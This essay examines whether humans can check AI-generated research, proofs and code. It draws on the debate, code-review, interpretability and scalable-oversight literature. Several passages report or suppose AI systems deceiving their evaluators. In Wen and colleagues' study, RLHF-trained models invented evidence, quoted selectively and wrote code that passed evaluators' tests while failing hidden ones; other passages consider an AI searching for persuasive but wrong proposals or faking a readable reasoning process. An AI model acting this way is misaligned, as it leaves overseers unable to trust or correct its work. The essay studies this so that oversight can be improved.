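The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that the refutation of Impagliazzo's hypothesis made him worry that AI models could leave people mainly verifying what AI discovers. AI safety researchers disagree about whether people could even verify those discoveries.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models with human feedback, holds that verification is much easier than generation in almost every area of research and development. He argues that it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and that even a mediocre researcher can often recognise an important new idea. Physicists found it far easier to see that quantum mechanics explains known phenomena than to devise the theory. Someone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can tell whether it works without being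 able to build one. For software, Christiano's claim assumes that reviewers can use the program, get clear explanations of what its programmers did and why, and have them write good tests. If he is right, people could delegate much of the research on AI safety to AI systems and check the results.

Eliezer Yudkowsky came to the opposite conclusion in "AGI Ruin", his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He claimed that if an AI's output were powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, people could not check it first and then safely use it. He argued that such a plan would have to rely on things the AI had worked out about the world and people had not, so people could not foresee all its effects. He compared this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not know why cold air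 would come out, because the design relies on physical laws they had never heard of.

This argument doesn't cover every powerful output, since a person can check a satisfying assignment that they could never have found. But nobody knows how to write a certificate that covers all the effects of a plan that acts on the physical world. The thirteenth-century observer could at least switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air, and Christiano's hardware examples also allow experiments. Yudkowsky answers that such trials are no use when the first failure could kill everyone.

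Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that checking often fails even in everyday life. If he researched any of his household purchases in depth, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he writes, he would usually find a flaw that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. One of his examples, which he has debated with Christiano, is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows air out of the room, so warm air from outside leaks in to replace it. The buyer feels a cold breeze and may never learn that a two-hose model would have cooled the room better.

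Wentworth expects the same when people delegate AI safety research to AI systems. He thinks the work will be bad in ways that matter, and that people won't know where to look for the problems. He gives Christiano's view almost no chance of being right, but still sees a significant chance that delegating most of this research will succeed.

One reader objected that when he learns more about popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he had missed. Another point in the discussion was that almost anything can look improvable after enough research, so what matters is how much research it takes. Wentworth agreed that his view was testable but said that testing it would require investigating many products in depth. His examples are convincing evidence that buyers miss defects, but weaker evidence about expert reviewers, who can spend months on one question with help from AI systems.

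### Stating what you want, and dealing with deception

Much of the disagreement depends on whether people can state the property they want. Wentworth's example is choosing the refrigerator that best serves his own long-term values. He could not write down a test for this, and if an AI gave him a formal proof that one model was best, he could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right. One commenter replied that complexity theory cannot help here, because the choice is not yet a well-defined problem. That seems right, and it limits how reassuring NP and the PCP theorem can be, since both concern questions that are already precisely defined.

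Software falls in between. Wentworth thinks that specifying exactly what a program should do in a formal language is often at least as much work as writing the program. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a related weakness in language models, which are much better at judging an answer against a specification than at writing a specification that lists every acceptable answer. They leave answers out without warning, so even a careful checker using such a list will reject good answers and have no reason to suspect the list.

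Facts are easier to check than to produce. People recognise a name on a list more readily than they recall it, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar difference in language models, where researchers can compare the results with known answers. The paper also warns that "generation-verification gap" is now used for several different phenomena, so evidence about one may not apply to another.

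*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the gap between finding and checking is even wider in creative work, because the writer has to find something both good and new while the judge only has to assess it. The paper calls this argument informal. It compares the effort of writing and judging but doesn't address whether the judgments are accurate. A reader can form an opinion of a story in ten minutes, but that opinion may be unreliable.

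Christiano and his critics also differ over what happens when the author is trying to deceive. If a property has an exact test, the author's motives hardly matter. For example, a satisfying assignment is correct even if a liar supplies it. But when reviewers rely on judgement, they usually assume that the author is trying to do good work. Wentworth considers all the ten-page proposals for making AI safe that a human evaluator would approve. He expects only a tiny fraction of them to be correct, because correctness is a demanding extra condition. If he is right, a system that searched only for proposals that would be approved would almost always find one that was persuasive but wrong.

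Christiano answered that the argument would apply just as well to human authors, implying that almost all of their persuasive work would be bad, which he thinks is only partly true. He accepts that fooling an evaluator is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. In a long evaluation, with well-informed critics looking for holes, he expects good work to become easier fairly quickly. Wentworth responded that human authors can see how they arrived at their proposals and can show others the process, while an AI could fake a process that people would find readable.

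Computer security is a useful test of these views because attackers deliberately hide flaws. An attacker can put all their effort into one hidden weakness, while a defender has to examine the whole program. Christiano replies that if an AI finds the weakness, people only have to confirm it, and that a claim that a program has a flaw can come with a certificate. Debate, in which AI systems point out errors in each other's arguments, relies partly on the same hope. Christiano looked at entries to a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

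Wentworth was not reassured, because people would mostly fail to notice flaws too subtle for them to recognise even with help, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. He mentioned juries, which often seem unable to tell which lawyer has found the real flaw in the other's case. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to recognise, then ten hours, then a hundred, to see how the difficulty grows. In software, someone who can't convince a reviewer that a weakness exists can prove it by breaking into the program, but a critic who finds a flaw in a plan for controlling a very powerful AI may have no equally safe way to demonstrate it.

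## How well do people check long arguments and large explanations?

People make mistakes even when every step is easy to check, and small error rates add up over a long argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that every step is right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps, it is about 1 in 22,000. A proof of 17 million steps would have a 99% chance of being free of errors only if its author got fewer than one step in 1.7 billion wrong on average.

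Checking reduces the risk. Suppose that someone who reads a flawed argument misses the error 10% of the time. If three people check it and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But people who learned a subject from the same textbooks tend to overlook the same things. Suppose that every checker misses the same 5% of errors, and that each independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each person still misses 10% of errors overall, but extra checkers now help much less:

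| Number of checkers | Chance that all miss the error, if independent | Chance that all miss it, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

When checkers share a blind spot, the chance that they all miss an error never falls below 5%, however many of them read the argument. The 1,000-step argument starts with a 63% chance of being flawed. If a flawed argument contains just one error, and nobody objects to a sound one, approval by three independent checkers cuts that chance to about 0.2%, while approval by three checkers with the shared blind spot cuts it only to about 8%.

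René Descartes worried in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he abandoned around 1628, that someone at the end of a long chain of reasoning may no longer remember the earlier links clearly. He advised going through the chain repeatedly, until he hardly relied on memory and seemed to see the whole at once. This resembles learning a chunk by practice, and it may work for a few dozen links. It does little to catch the errors a person tends to miss, because the same person does the rereading.

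David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), observed that mathematicians do not fully trust a proof they have just found. Their confidence grows each time they go over it, and again when their friends and then other scholars approve. He argued that if each addition in a long sum were certain, the total would be certain too, so our doubts about long sums must extend a little to short ones. He added that our estimate of our own reliability may also be wrong, as may our estimate of that estimate, and concluded that reason alone would eventually reduce all confidence to nothing. Critics reply that a second look at one's own reliability can raise confidence as well as lower it. This objection does not affect Hume's more modest point that confidence should fall as an argument gets longer.

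### Mathematicians judging proofs

Even mathematicians, who are trained to check arguments, can disagree about a short one. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when shown a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

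This experiment doesn't measure how often mathematicians miss errors. Someone who had overlooked a gap would probably change their verdict on seeing it. Many who accepted the argument seem to have thought the gap didn't matter, and Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. Someone who relies on several checkers therefore needs to know what standard each one applied.

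The disagreement may be smaller for ordinary proofs. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, but largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods. They also knew that colleagues might not share their view of the unusual arguments. These results are only partly reassuring, because an AI's proof may well be unusual.

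Readers also consider who wrote a proof. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes interviews in which nine mathematicians judged six arguments, and their verdicts on identical arguments depended on whether the supposed author was a colleague or an undergraduate. This can be reasonable, since an expert who skips a step can probably fill it in and a student may not be able to. It is much less clear what to assume about an AI. Terence Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, so bad writing was a sign that readers should be careful. AI systems have, in Tao's words, "broken that signal", because they write well whether or not they are right.

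Another shortcut is to trust a proof because other mathematicians have read it, which Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos identified as one of the ways mathematicians evaluate their colleagues' proofs. This saves a lot of work, but the approval of ten people may then rest on two careful readings, and the calculation that assumes independent checkers no longer applies.

Careful expert reading does find serious errors. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in lectures in 1993, the mathematicians in the audience applauded and newspapers announced that he had solved the problem. A reviewer then found a significant flaw, and Wiles needed another year to fix it, according to Live Science. The applause had been poor evidence that the proof was complete. The theorem survived, however, so a wrong step does not always mean a wrong conclusion.

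### Reviewing code

Software developers routinely check each other's code before adding it to a program, and researchers can measure how well they do this by planting defects in the code. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, to review three changes to the code of a text editor that few of them knew (*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, 2019). The changes had 31 lines with 3 defects, 233 lines with 10 defects, and 490 lines with 9 defects.

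The developers found 59% of the defects in the small change but only 35% of those in the larger ones. The larger changes may have contained harder defects, so the researchers also compared one type of defect that appeared in both, a function call with two values in the wrong order. A reviewer could notice this by comparing the call with the function's definition elsewhere. In the small change, 38 of 50 developers (76%) found the swap. One of the larger changes contained two such swaps, and of the developers who reviewed that change first, only about a third found either one.

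Of the 50 developers, 45 also took a working memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing sums. Their scores had almost no relation to how many defects they found overall (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). But their scores correlated modestly (0.24) with finding defects that required combining information from several parts of the code. This fits the idea that working memory matters little for checking a single line but somewhat more for noticing that two distant lines conflict.

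The time developers spent predicted how many defects they found better than working memory did, with a correlation of 0.44 for defects spread across several parts of the code. This correlation doesn't prove that more time would have helped everyone, since careful people may choose to take longer. But the developers had no time limit, and most stopped well before they had found every defect. They spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second, where they found fewer defects.

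Reviewers also pay less attention to some parts of the code than to others. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) describes an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which reviewers were less likely to notice bugs in files that appeared lower in the list. Rahman and Codabux, in *Breaking the Alphabet*, warn that the default file order may cause reviewers to miss bugs. If all reviewers read from top to bottom and tire near the end, they are more likely to miss bugs in the same files, whatever their knowledge. Starting each reviewer at a different file might make their misses more independent. Baum and colleagues tested grouping related pieces of code together and found no statistically significant effect. Checklists seem more promising, and Horizons reports that they made reviews more efficient in an experiment at the University of Zurich.

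AI agents can produce code faster than people can read it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised such agents. Some were very strict, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. But many avoided a full review by checking the agent's plan and assuming the agent had followed it, treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.

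Developers found it harder to understand code they hadn't written, and when they asked an agent to fix one problem, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. They were most trusting in the areas they knew least about. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said they had reviewed every line and the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. This is sensible if the agents make independent mistakes, but models trained on similar data may well make the same ones.

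These interviews show what developers say they do, not how many bugs they miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company, and most of the 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks. But the developers were experienced, knew that agents make mistakes, and had the code in front of them, and they still skipped much of the checking because it took too long.

### When does an explanation become too large?

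Longer explanations take more time to check, but adding new concepts can increase that time more than adding lines does. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online and asked them to check meal recommendations for imaginary aliens. Participants saw a set of rules, some facts about the alien and a suggested meal, and decided whether the meal fitted the rules. For example, the rules might say that a coughing alien counts as "windy", and that on a windy weekend it wants fruit and grains. Because the aliens were imaginary, participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

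The researchers varied the number of rules from two to ten. Each extra line added three to four seconds to the time people took. Each new concept, like "windy", added about five seconds in the medicine version of the task and about eight in the meal version.

Lage, Chen and colleagues recruited 900 people for a larger experiment, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), and kept the 367 who passed practice questions and did not appear to get distracted. New concepts increased response times by up to about 20 seconds, compared with about 10 for longer explanations. Repeating the same terms in several rules made little difference. People found it easier to work out a recommendation from the rules than to say whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact changed, which is closer to a test of understanding than of checking.

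Surprisingly, people were faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full each time than when they gave it a name. Each question was about a different alien, so people had little chance to learn the new names. The same thing happened to Smith's subjects who studied a code for binary digits for only a few minutes. A name saves effort by turning several items into one chunk, but only once the reader knows it well. Until then, it is one more thing to look up. An AI's explanation that introduces hundreds of new concepts could therefore be very slow to check at first, even if those concepts make it shorter.

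Neither experiment found that larger explanations made people much less accurate. The researchers had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so participants mostly handled the extra difficulty by taking longer. That is encouraging if checkers are willing to take their time, but these were online workers who saw at most ten lines of rules. The results are weak evidence about how well people would check a thousand lines, where they would have to remember what they had read or go back to it.

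Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), they showed people apartment prices estimated by models. Some people could see how a model calculated each price and others could not. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were best at predicting its estimates. But people who saw a transparent model were worse at noticing and correcting for its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. People following the details of a calculation may not stop to ask whether the price makes sense for that apartment.

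### The human window and the cognitive window

In the early 1980s, the AI pioneer Donald Michie coined the term "human window" for the limited range of programs that people can follow. A program could play a chess endgame by looking up every position in an enormous table or by working out all the possible moves from scratch, but nobody could memorise the table or do all that calculation in their head. People can only use rules that lie between these two extremes and need a modest amount of both memory and calculation.

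Michie later proposed a test of whether a machine can explain what it has learned. A weak learner uses data to get better at a task, and a strong learner can also write down what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches what it has learned to people, who then do the task better themselves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that researchers can therefore test the quality of an explanation instead of relying on how convincing it sounds.

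Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, used this test to look for explanations that make people worse at a task. They proposed a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first is on the size of the rule, because they assumed that people learn a rule by searching through possible ones and that an explanation does harm if there are too many possibilities. The second is on the effort of using the rule, which won't help if following it takes as much work as solving the problem directly.

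The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a rule has n parts, each built from one of m templates with at most j conditions, and there are p basic concepts, then there are mⁿ × p^((1+j)n) possible rules. In the experiment, m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, which gives 32ⁿ. That is about a thousand possible rules with two parts, a million with four, and 34 billion with seven.

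The experiment used a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players compete for territory on three islands. The researchers tested how well people played, then showed them examples of good and bad moves. Half of the participants also received explanations based on a strategy that a computer had learned. For example, a player can win in two moves by creating two threats at once while the opponent has none, because the opponent can block only one. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 people from an online marketplace.

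The explanations had no clear effect on how people played positions that they could win in one move, where the rule was no easier to use than looking for the winning move. They helped with positions that took two moves. For positions that took three, the rule had seven parts, and people who received it played worse than before. They may have remembered only part of the rule, and using part of a strategy can lead to worse play than having no strategy.

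Ai and colleagues estimated the first limit from how much of the strategy people could put into words, which was about two parts for the online group and four for a small group of students. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers then used results from the same people to confirm the limit. The main comparison of play included only nine students, and earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. The participants also had to learn the rule and then play without it. Someone checking an argument can keep the rule on the page, so the limit for checking should be much higher.

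### Explanations that let people verify the answer

An explanation's size may matter less than whether it lets the reader check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) examines why explanations so rarely help people make better decisions with an AI's advice. Fok and Weld count an explanation as successful if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, and they argue that it can achieve this only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

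Their clearest example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall. The path is a certificate. If it crosses a wall, the AI's explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way through, and other certificates have the same limitation.

Most explanations in the research literature don't let people check whether the AI's answer is right. For example, an AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list the facts that most influenced its prediction, such as the defendant's age. Even if the list is accurate, a judge can't tell from it whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld therefore consider an explanation's faithfulness to the model's actual computation largely irrelevant to decisions about a single case. They accept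 that faithful explanations may be useful for other purposes, such as finding bugs in the model.

One paper lists 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and each time the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In the remaining three it did, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. In some experiments, people did worse with explanations because they trusted the AI more even when it was wrong.

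The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so for experiments whose results had already appeared. They also say that verifiability is a matter of degree, which leaves room for judgement. Most of the examples are small tasks for non-experts. But Fok and Weld's basic point doesn't depend on the size of the task, because even an expert who studied a list of influential factors for a year would not learn from it whether a particular prediction is correct.

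One of the five successes came from AI safety research. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer difficult exam questions, and questions about a story of about 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to look at. People could discuss each question with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. They could ask it to explain itself, look for inconsistencies and use their own judgement. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. But only five people did each task, and the researchers left out one person from each group who had done much better than the others without help.

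### Models that learn to convince

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models to produce answers that people rate highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, a model can get better ratings by learning to write wrong answers that look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after this training. The 35 people who judged the reading questions had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. They chose between two answers after reading the model's argument for one of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per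 program and could run it on their own tests.

The training made people approve the models' answers more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but barely made the answers more accurate. The researchers also looked at questions that the models got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
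|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first case, people were wrong about 58.5% of all the model's answers after training, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The evaluators made an effort, using all three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on programs after the models were trained than before. The models had learned to invent more plausible evidence, quote selectively from the passage and stop contradicting themselves. Their programs became harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on tests, which incorrect programs often passed. In one example, a model's program before training passed 58.3% of a set of tests hidden from the evaluators, but failed the first test an evaluator tried.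 After training, the model wrote a program that passed only 26.8% of the hidden tests but all of the evaluator's.

In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to use as the reward, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this stand-in because their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests. It matched people's judgements almost as well as those judgements matched each other, but a developer with more demanding tests might get a different result. When the researchers trained models on whether their answers were correct, the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward and is not inevitable as models become more capable.

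The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a year later also relied on passing tests in a similar way. Some recognised that this is only as safe as the tests themselves, and one thought people should take full responsibility for reviewing them. The danger is greatest when a model has learned during training what reviewers usually test for, because it can then pass the tests without solving the problem. Using different methods of checking helps here for the same reason that using independent checkers does.

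### What more time and expertise would change

People could have answered the reading questions correctly with more time, since the correct answers Wen and colleagues used for comparison came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Nobody can read a long passage properly in three minutes, so the experiment shows how easily a model can exploit hurried evaluators. It is weak evidence about how well a mathematician can check a proof in six months, or how well a team can check an explanation when it can run its own experiments.

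Expertise also helps. A specialist already knows many of the concepts that slowed down the people in the alien experiments, and can immediately see that an apartment's price is absurd. But Scholze's earlier proof had convinced some of the best mathematicians in the field before anyone found its fatal mistake. Experts who share an assumption may keep it however long they read. None of these experiments tested experts who had months to study one very large explanation, so nobody knows how much unlimited time would reduce the 10% or the 5% in the opening arithmetic.

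A very large explanation also takes so long to read that little time is left for careful checking. The developers in the experiment by Baum and colleagues reviewed the larger changes at about 14 lines a minute and missed almost two-thirds of the defects. At that pace, one person would need about ten years of full-time work to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof once.

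## Can the checking be divided among people who each see only a part?

If 2,500 people could divide up reading that would take one person ten years, they would finish in about a day. Researchers use the term decomposition for splitting a question or an argument into parts that different people can judge separately, so that nobody has to read the whole thing, let alone hold it in mind.

Suppose an argument is shaped like a tree. The main claim rests on ten supporting claims, each of those rests on ten more, and each of those rests on ten simple statements that a person can check directly, for instance by looking up a fact. The tree ends in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 of these statements, called leaves. The other 111 claims (1 + 10 + 100) sit above the leaves, and somebody has to decide for each whether its ten supports, if true, would establish it. That makes 1,111 judgements, none of which requires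 a person to see more than eleven statements. If each judgement takes three minutes, 1,111 people working at the same time could check the whole tree in three minutes.

With eight levels instead of three, the tree could hold 100 million leaves, more than enough for the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. But dividing the work doesn't reduce the total. People would have to make about 19 million judgements. At three minutes per judgement, that would take 10,000 people about 94 hours each.

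All this assumes that errors are visible to someone who sees only a claim and its immediate supports. This is true in strict logic, where every term has a fixed meaning. If all 1,000 leaves are true and all 111 steps are valid, the main claim must be true. So if the main claim is false, at least one judge is looking at a false leaf or an invalid step. This isn't guaranteed for arguments in ordinary language.

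False alarms are a problem too. Suppose judges wrongly object to a good step or leaf only 1% of the time. The chance that a sound tree draws no objections is then 0.99^1111, or about 1 in 70,000, so a rule that rejects an argument after one objection would reject almost every sound tree. More careful judges could review the objections with fairly little extra work, because there would be only about 11 (1% of 1,111).

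### Early trials

Turing imagined clerks who could each do one step of a calculation, as long as each left a note for the next. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a similar experiment with programmers, run between September and November 2018. The 103 volunteers worked on mathematical programming problems for ten minutes at a time, then passed their code and notes to someone who had not seen the problem before. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

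The longest chain had 41 players. One line of its code set a value to "False" when it should have been true, and the mistake was still there when the last player took over, because ten minutes was too short to understand the large problem and find the bug. One participant recalled making the most progress when the notes ended with a clear task that required no knowledge of the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Other notes took the full ten minutes to read. The result is weak evidence against dividing work, since the players were new to it and many problems got little attention. But it does suggest that writing the notes is much harder than it seems from the example of Turing's clerks.

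The research organisation Ought, which had helped with the relay, tested trees of claims in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a small tree to support the claim, with quotations from the review as leaves, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. The researchers accepted the main claim only if the judges, taken together, found every step likely.

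Judges who saw the main claim with no argument did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69%). It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the results, and three other ways of combining them gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, even though the trees averaged only about four steps.

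Some mistakes came directly from the judges' narrow view. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which suggested teenagers. Remarks elsewhere in the review implied that they were older (one had finished college), but the second expert couldn't fit this scattered evidence into a short quotation. In another tree, the supporting evidence was about a film's politics and a reviewer's pleasure that the film was spreading despite a ban in China. Judges didn't notice that nothing showed the reviewer was pleased about the spread of its political message in particular. Ought suggested letting critics object in their own words, which would probably have helped in both cases.

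Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried decomposition on whole novels. They cut each book into passages and trained GPT-3 to summarise each passage, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until only one was left. The people who trained it compared each summary only with the text it was made from, which might itself be a string of summaries. None of them had to read a novel of 100,000 words, which would have made each piece of feedback more than 50 times as expensive.

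The researchers paid two people per book to read 40 popular new books and rate the final summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5, but summaries written by people were much better on average. The ratings for whole books were also well below those for any single stage. Each stage had looked good to the people who judged it, but small errors had accumulated.

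Some of these errors could not be detected from a single passage. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he was asking her to dance. A person who saw only the passage might well have approved the summary. Wu and colleagues also worried about mysteries, where a detail turns out to matter 200 pages later, and about resentment that builds up through hints too small for any chapter summary to mention. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at once. Later models can read a whole novel and so can avoid such mistakes, but a person who checks their work one passage at a time can still miss them.

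### Dividing by expertise, and criticising the critics

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes another way to divide the work, based on the fact that a specialist who can't solve a problem can often rule out one answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. In the scheme, each question has several possible answers, each assigned to one specialist. The organisers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the correct answer is theirs. Usually it isn't, which rules out one option.

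These rejections are enough to estimate how often an AI is right. On a question with K options, the AI never picks the option the specialist ruled out when it answers correctly, and picks it one time in K − 1 when it answers wrongly. So if the AI avoids the ruled-out option on a share q of questions, its accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and q = 90%, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. A rejection carries less information than a full answer, and at this accuracy the organisers need about 3.9 rejections to match one full answer. With ten options and an accuracy of 80%, they need 11.

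This is a clever way to measure an AI whose answers no single expert could grade. But it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right, and it works only for questions with a fixed list of options and a reliable specialist for each option.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether criticising a criticism is easier than criticising an answer. Two people answered a question, and a critic compared their answers and gave a verdict. A second-level critic compared two such verdicts, and a third-level critic compared two second-level verdicts. The 32 participants all had degrees, and each task had 64 multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the first answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at the three levels of criticism, while each person still took about 15 minutes.

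Some of that gain came from using more people. A third-level verdict takes about as much work as seven separate answers, and a majority vote among seven answers was right 86% of the time. A vote among second-level critics, with the same total effort, was right 91% of the time. The third level added less than three percentage points over that vote, or about two questions out of 64.

The third level usually made things worse when AI models wrote the answers and the earlier criticism, on harder questions where the models did better than the participants:

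| Task and AI model | People answering alone | First-level critics | Second-level critics | Third-level critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People gained a lot from reading the AI's work, and in most cases their verdicts were more accurate than the AI output they were judging. But a chain of critics can't be relied on to correct an error that everyone at the lower levels has made. When AI models also served as the critics and both initial answers were wrong, one model reached the right answer only about 1% of the time. Critics at higher levels also had to read everything that came before, so the scheme does not keep each person's share of the checking small.

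### Debate follows one branch of the tree

Debate reduces the total amount of checking. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems compete to convince a human judge. Both see the question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

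Suppose Alice presents the tree with 1,000 leaves, and Bob thinks its conclusion is false. Bob picks the one support out of ten that he considers wrong. Alice defends it with its own ten supports, Bob picks one of those, and after one more choice they reach a leaf. The judge checks only that leaf. If Bob thinks a claim's supports are true but don't establish it, he can challenge that step instead. If Bob is good at finding errors, his failure to find one is evidence that the whole tree is sound.

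Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose Alice says 78,499. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and she claims 41,538 primes below 500,000 and 36,961 above. Bob knows the second figure is one too high, so he challenges it, and Alice has to split that range the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which Alice counted as prime and Bob says is not. The judge only has to confirm that Alice's figures add up and then test that number. The argument can keep its ordinary form, unlike a proof rewritten for the PCP theorem, because an opponent points to the error.

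A judge who checks certificates from a single author can handle NP. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe this class is much larger than NP. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer if both sides play optimally. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to read at most a fixed multiple of log n bits of the debate, where n is the size of the problem. Doubling the size of the problem therefore adds only a fixed number of bits to the judge's reading.

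"Optimally" means that each debater always finds the best possible move, which could take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, and say that debate depends in practice on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can show.

Their experiment was encouraging but very simple. The judge was a small program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two AI debaters chose which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but few real disputes rule out lying about the evidence.

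Trials with human judges have had mixed results. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people with only limited access to a passage read arguments for two possible answers and then counter-arguments, which did not help them answer. Wen, Lou and colleagues review later work in which debate did better on questions about long passages. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) reported promising results with people, and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) with AI models. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of reasoning tasks and found limited benefits. Debate may suit reading questions unusually well because a debater can often settle the matter by quoting the passage, whereas an argument about physics or economics may have no such text to quote.

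### When nobody can find the flaw

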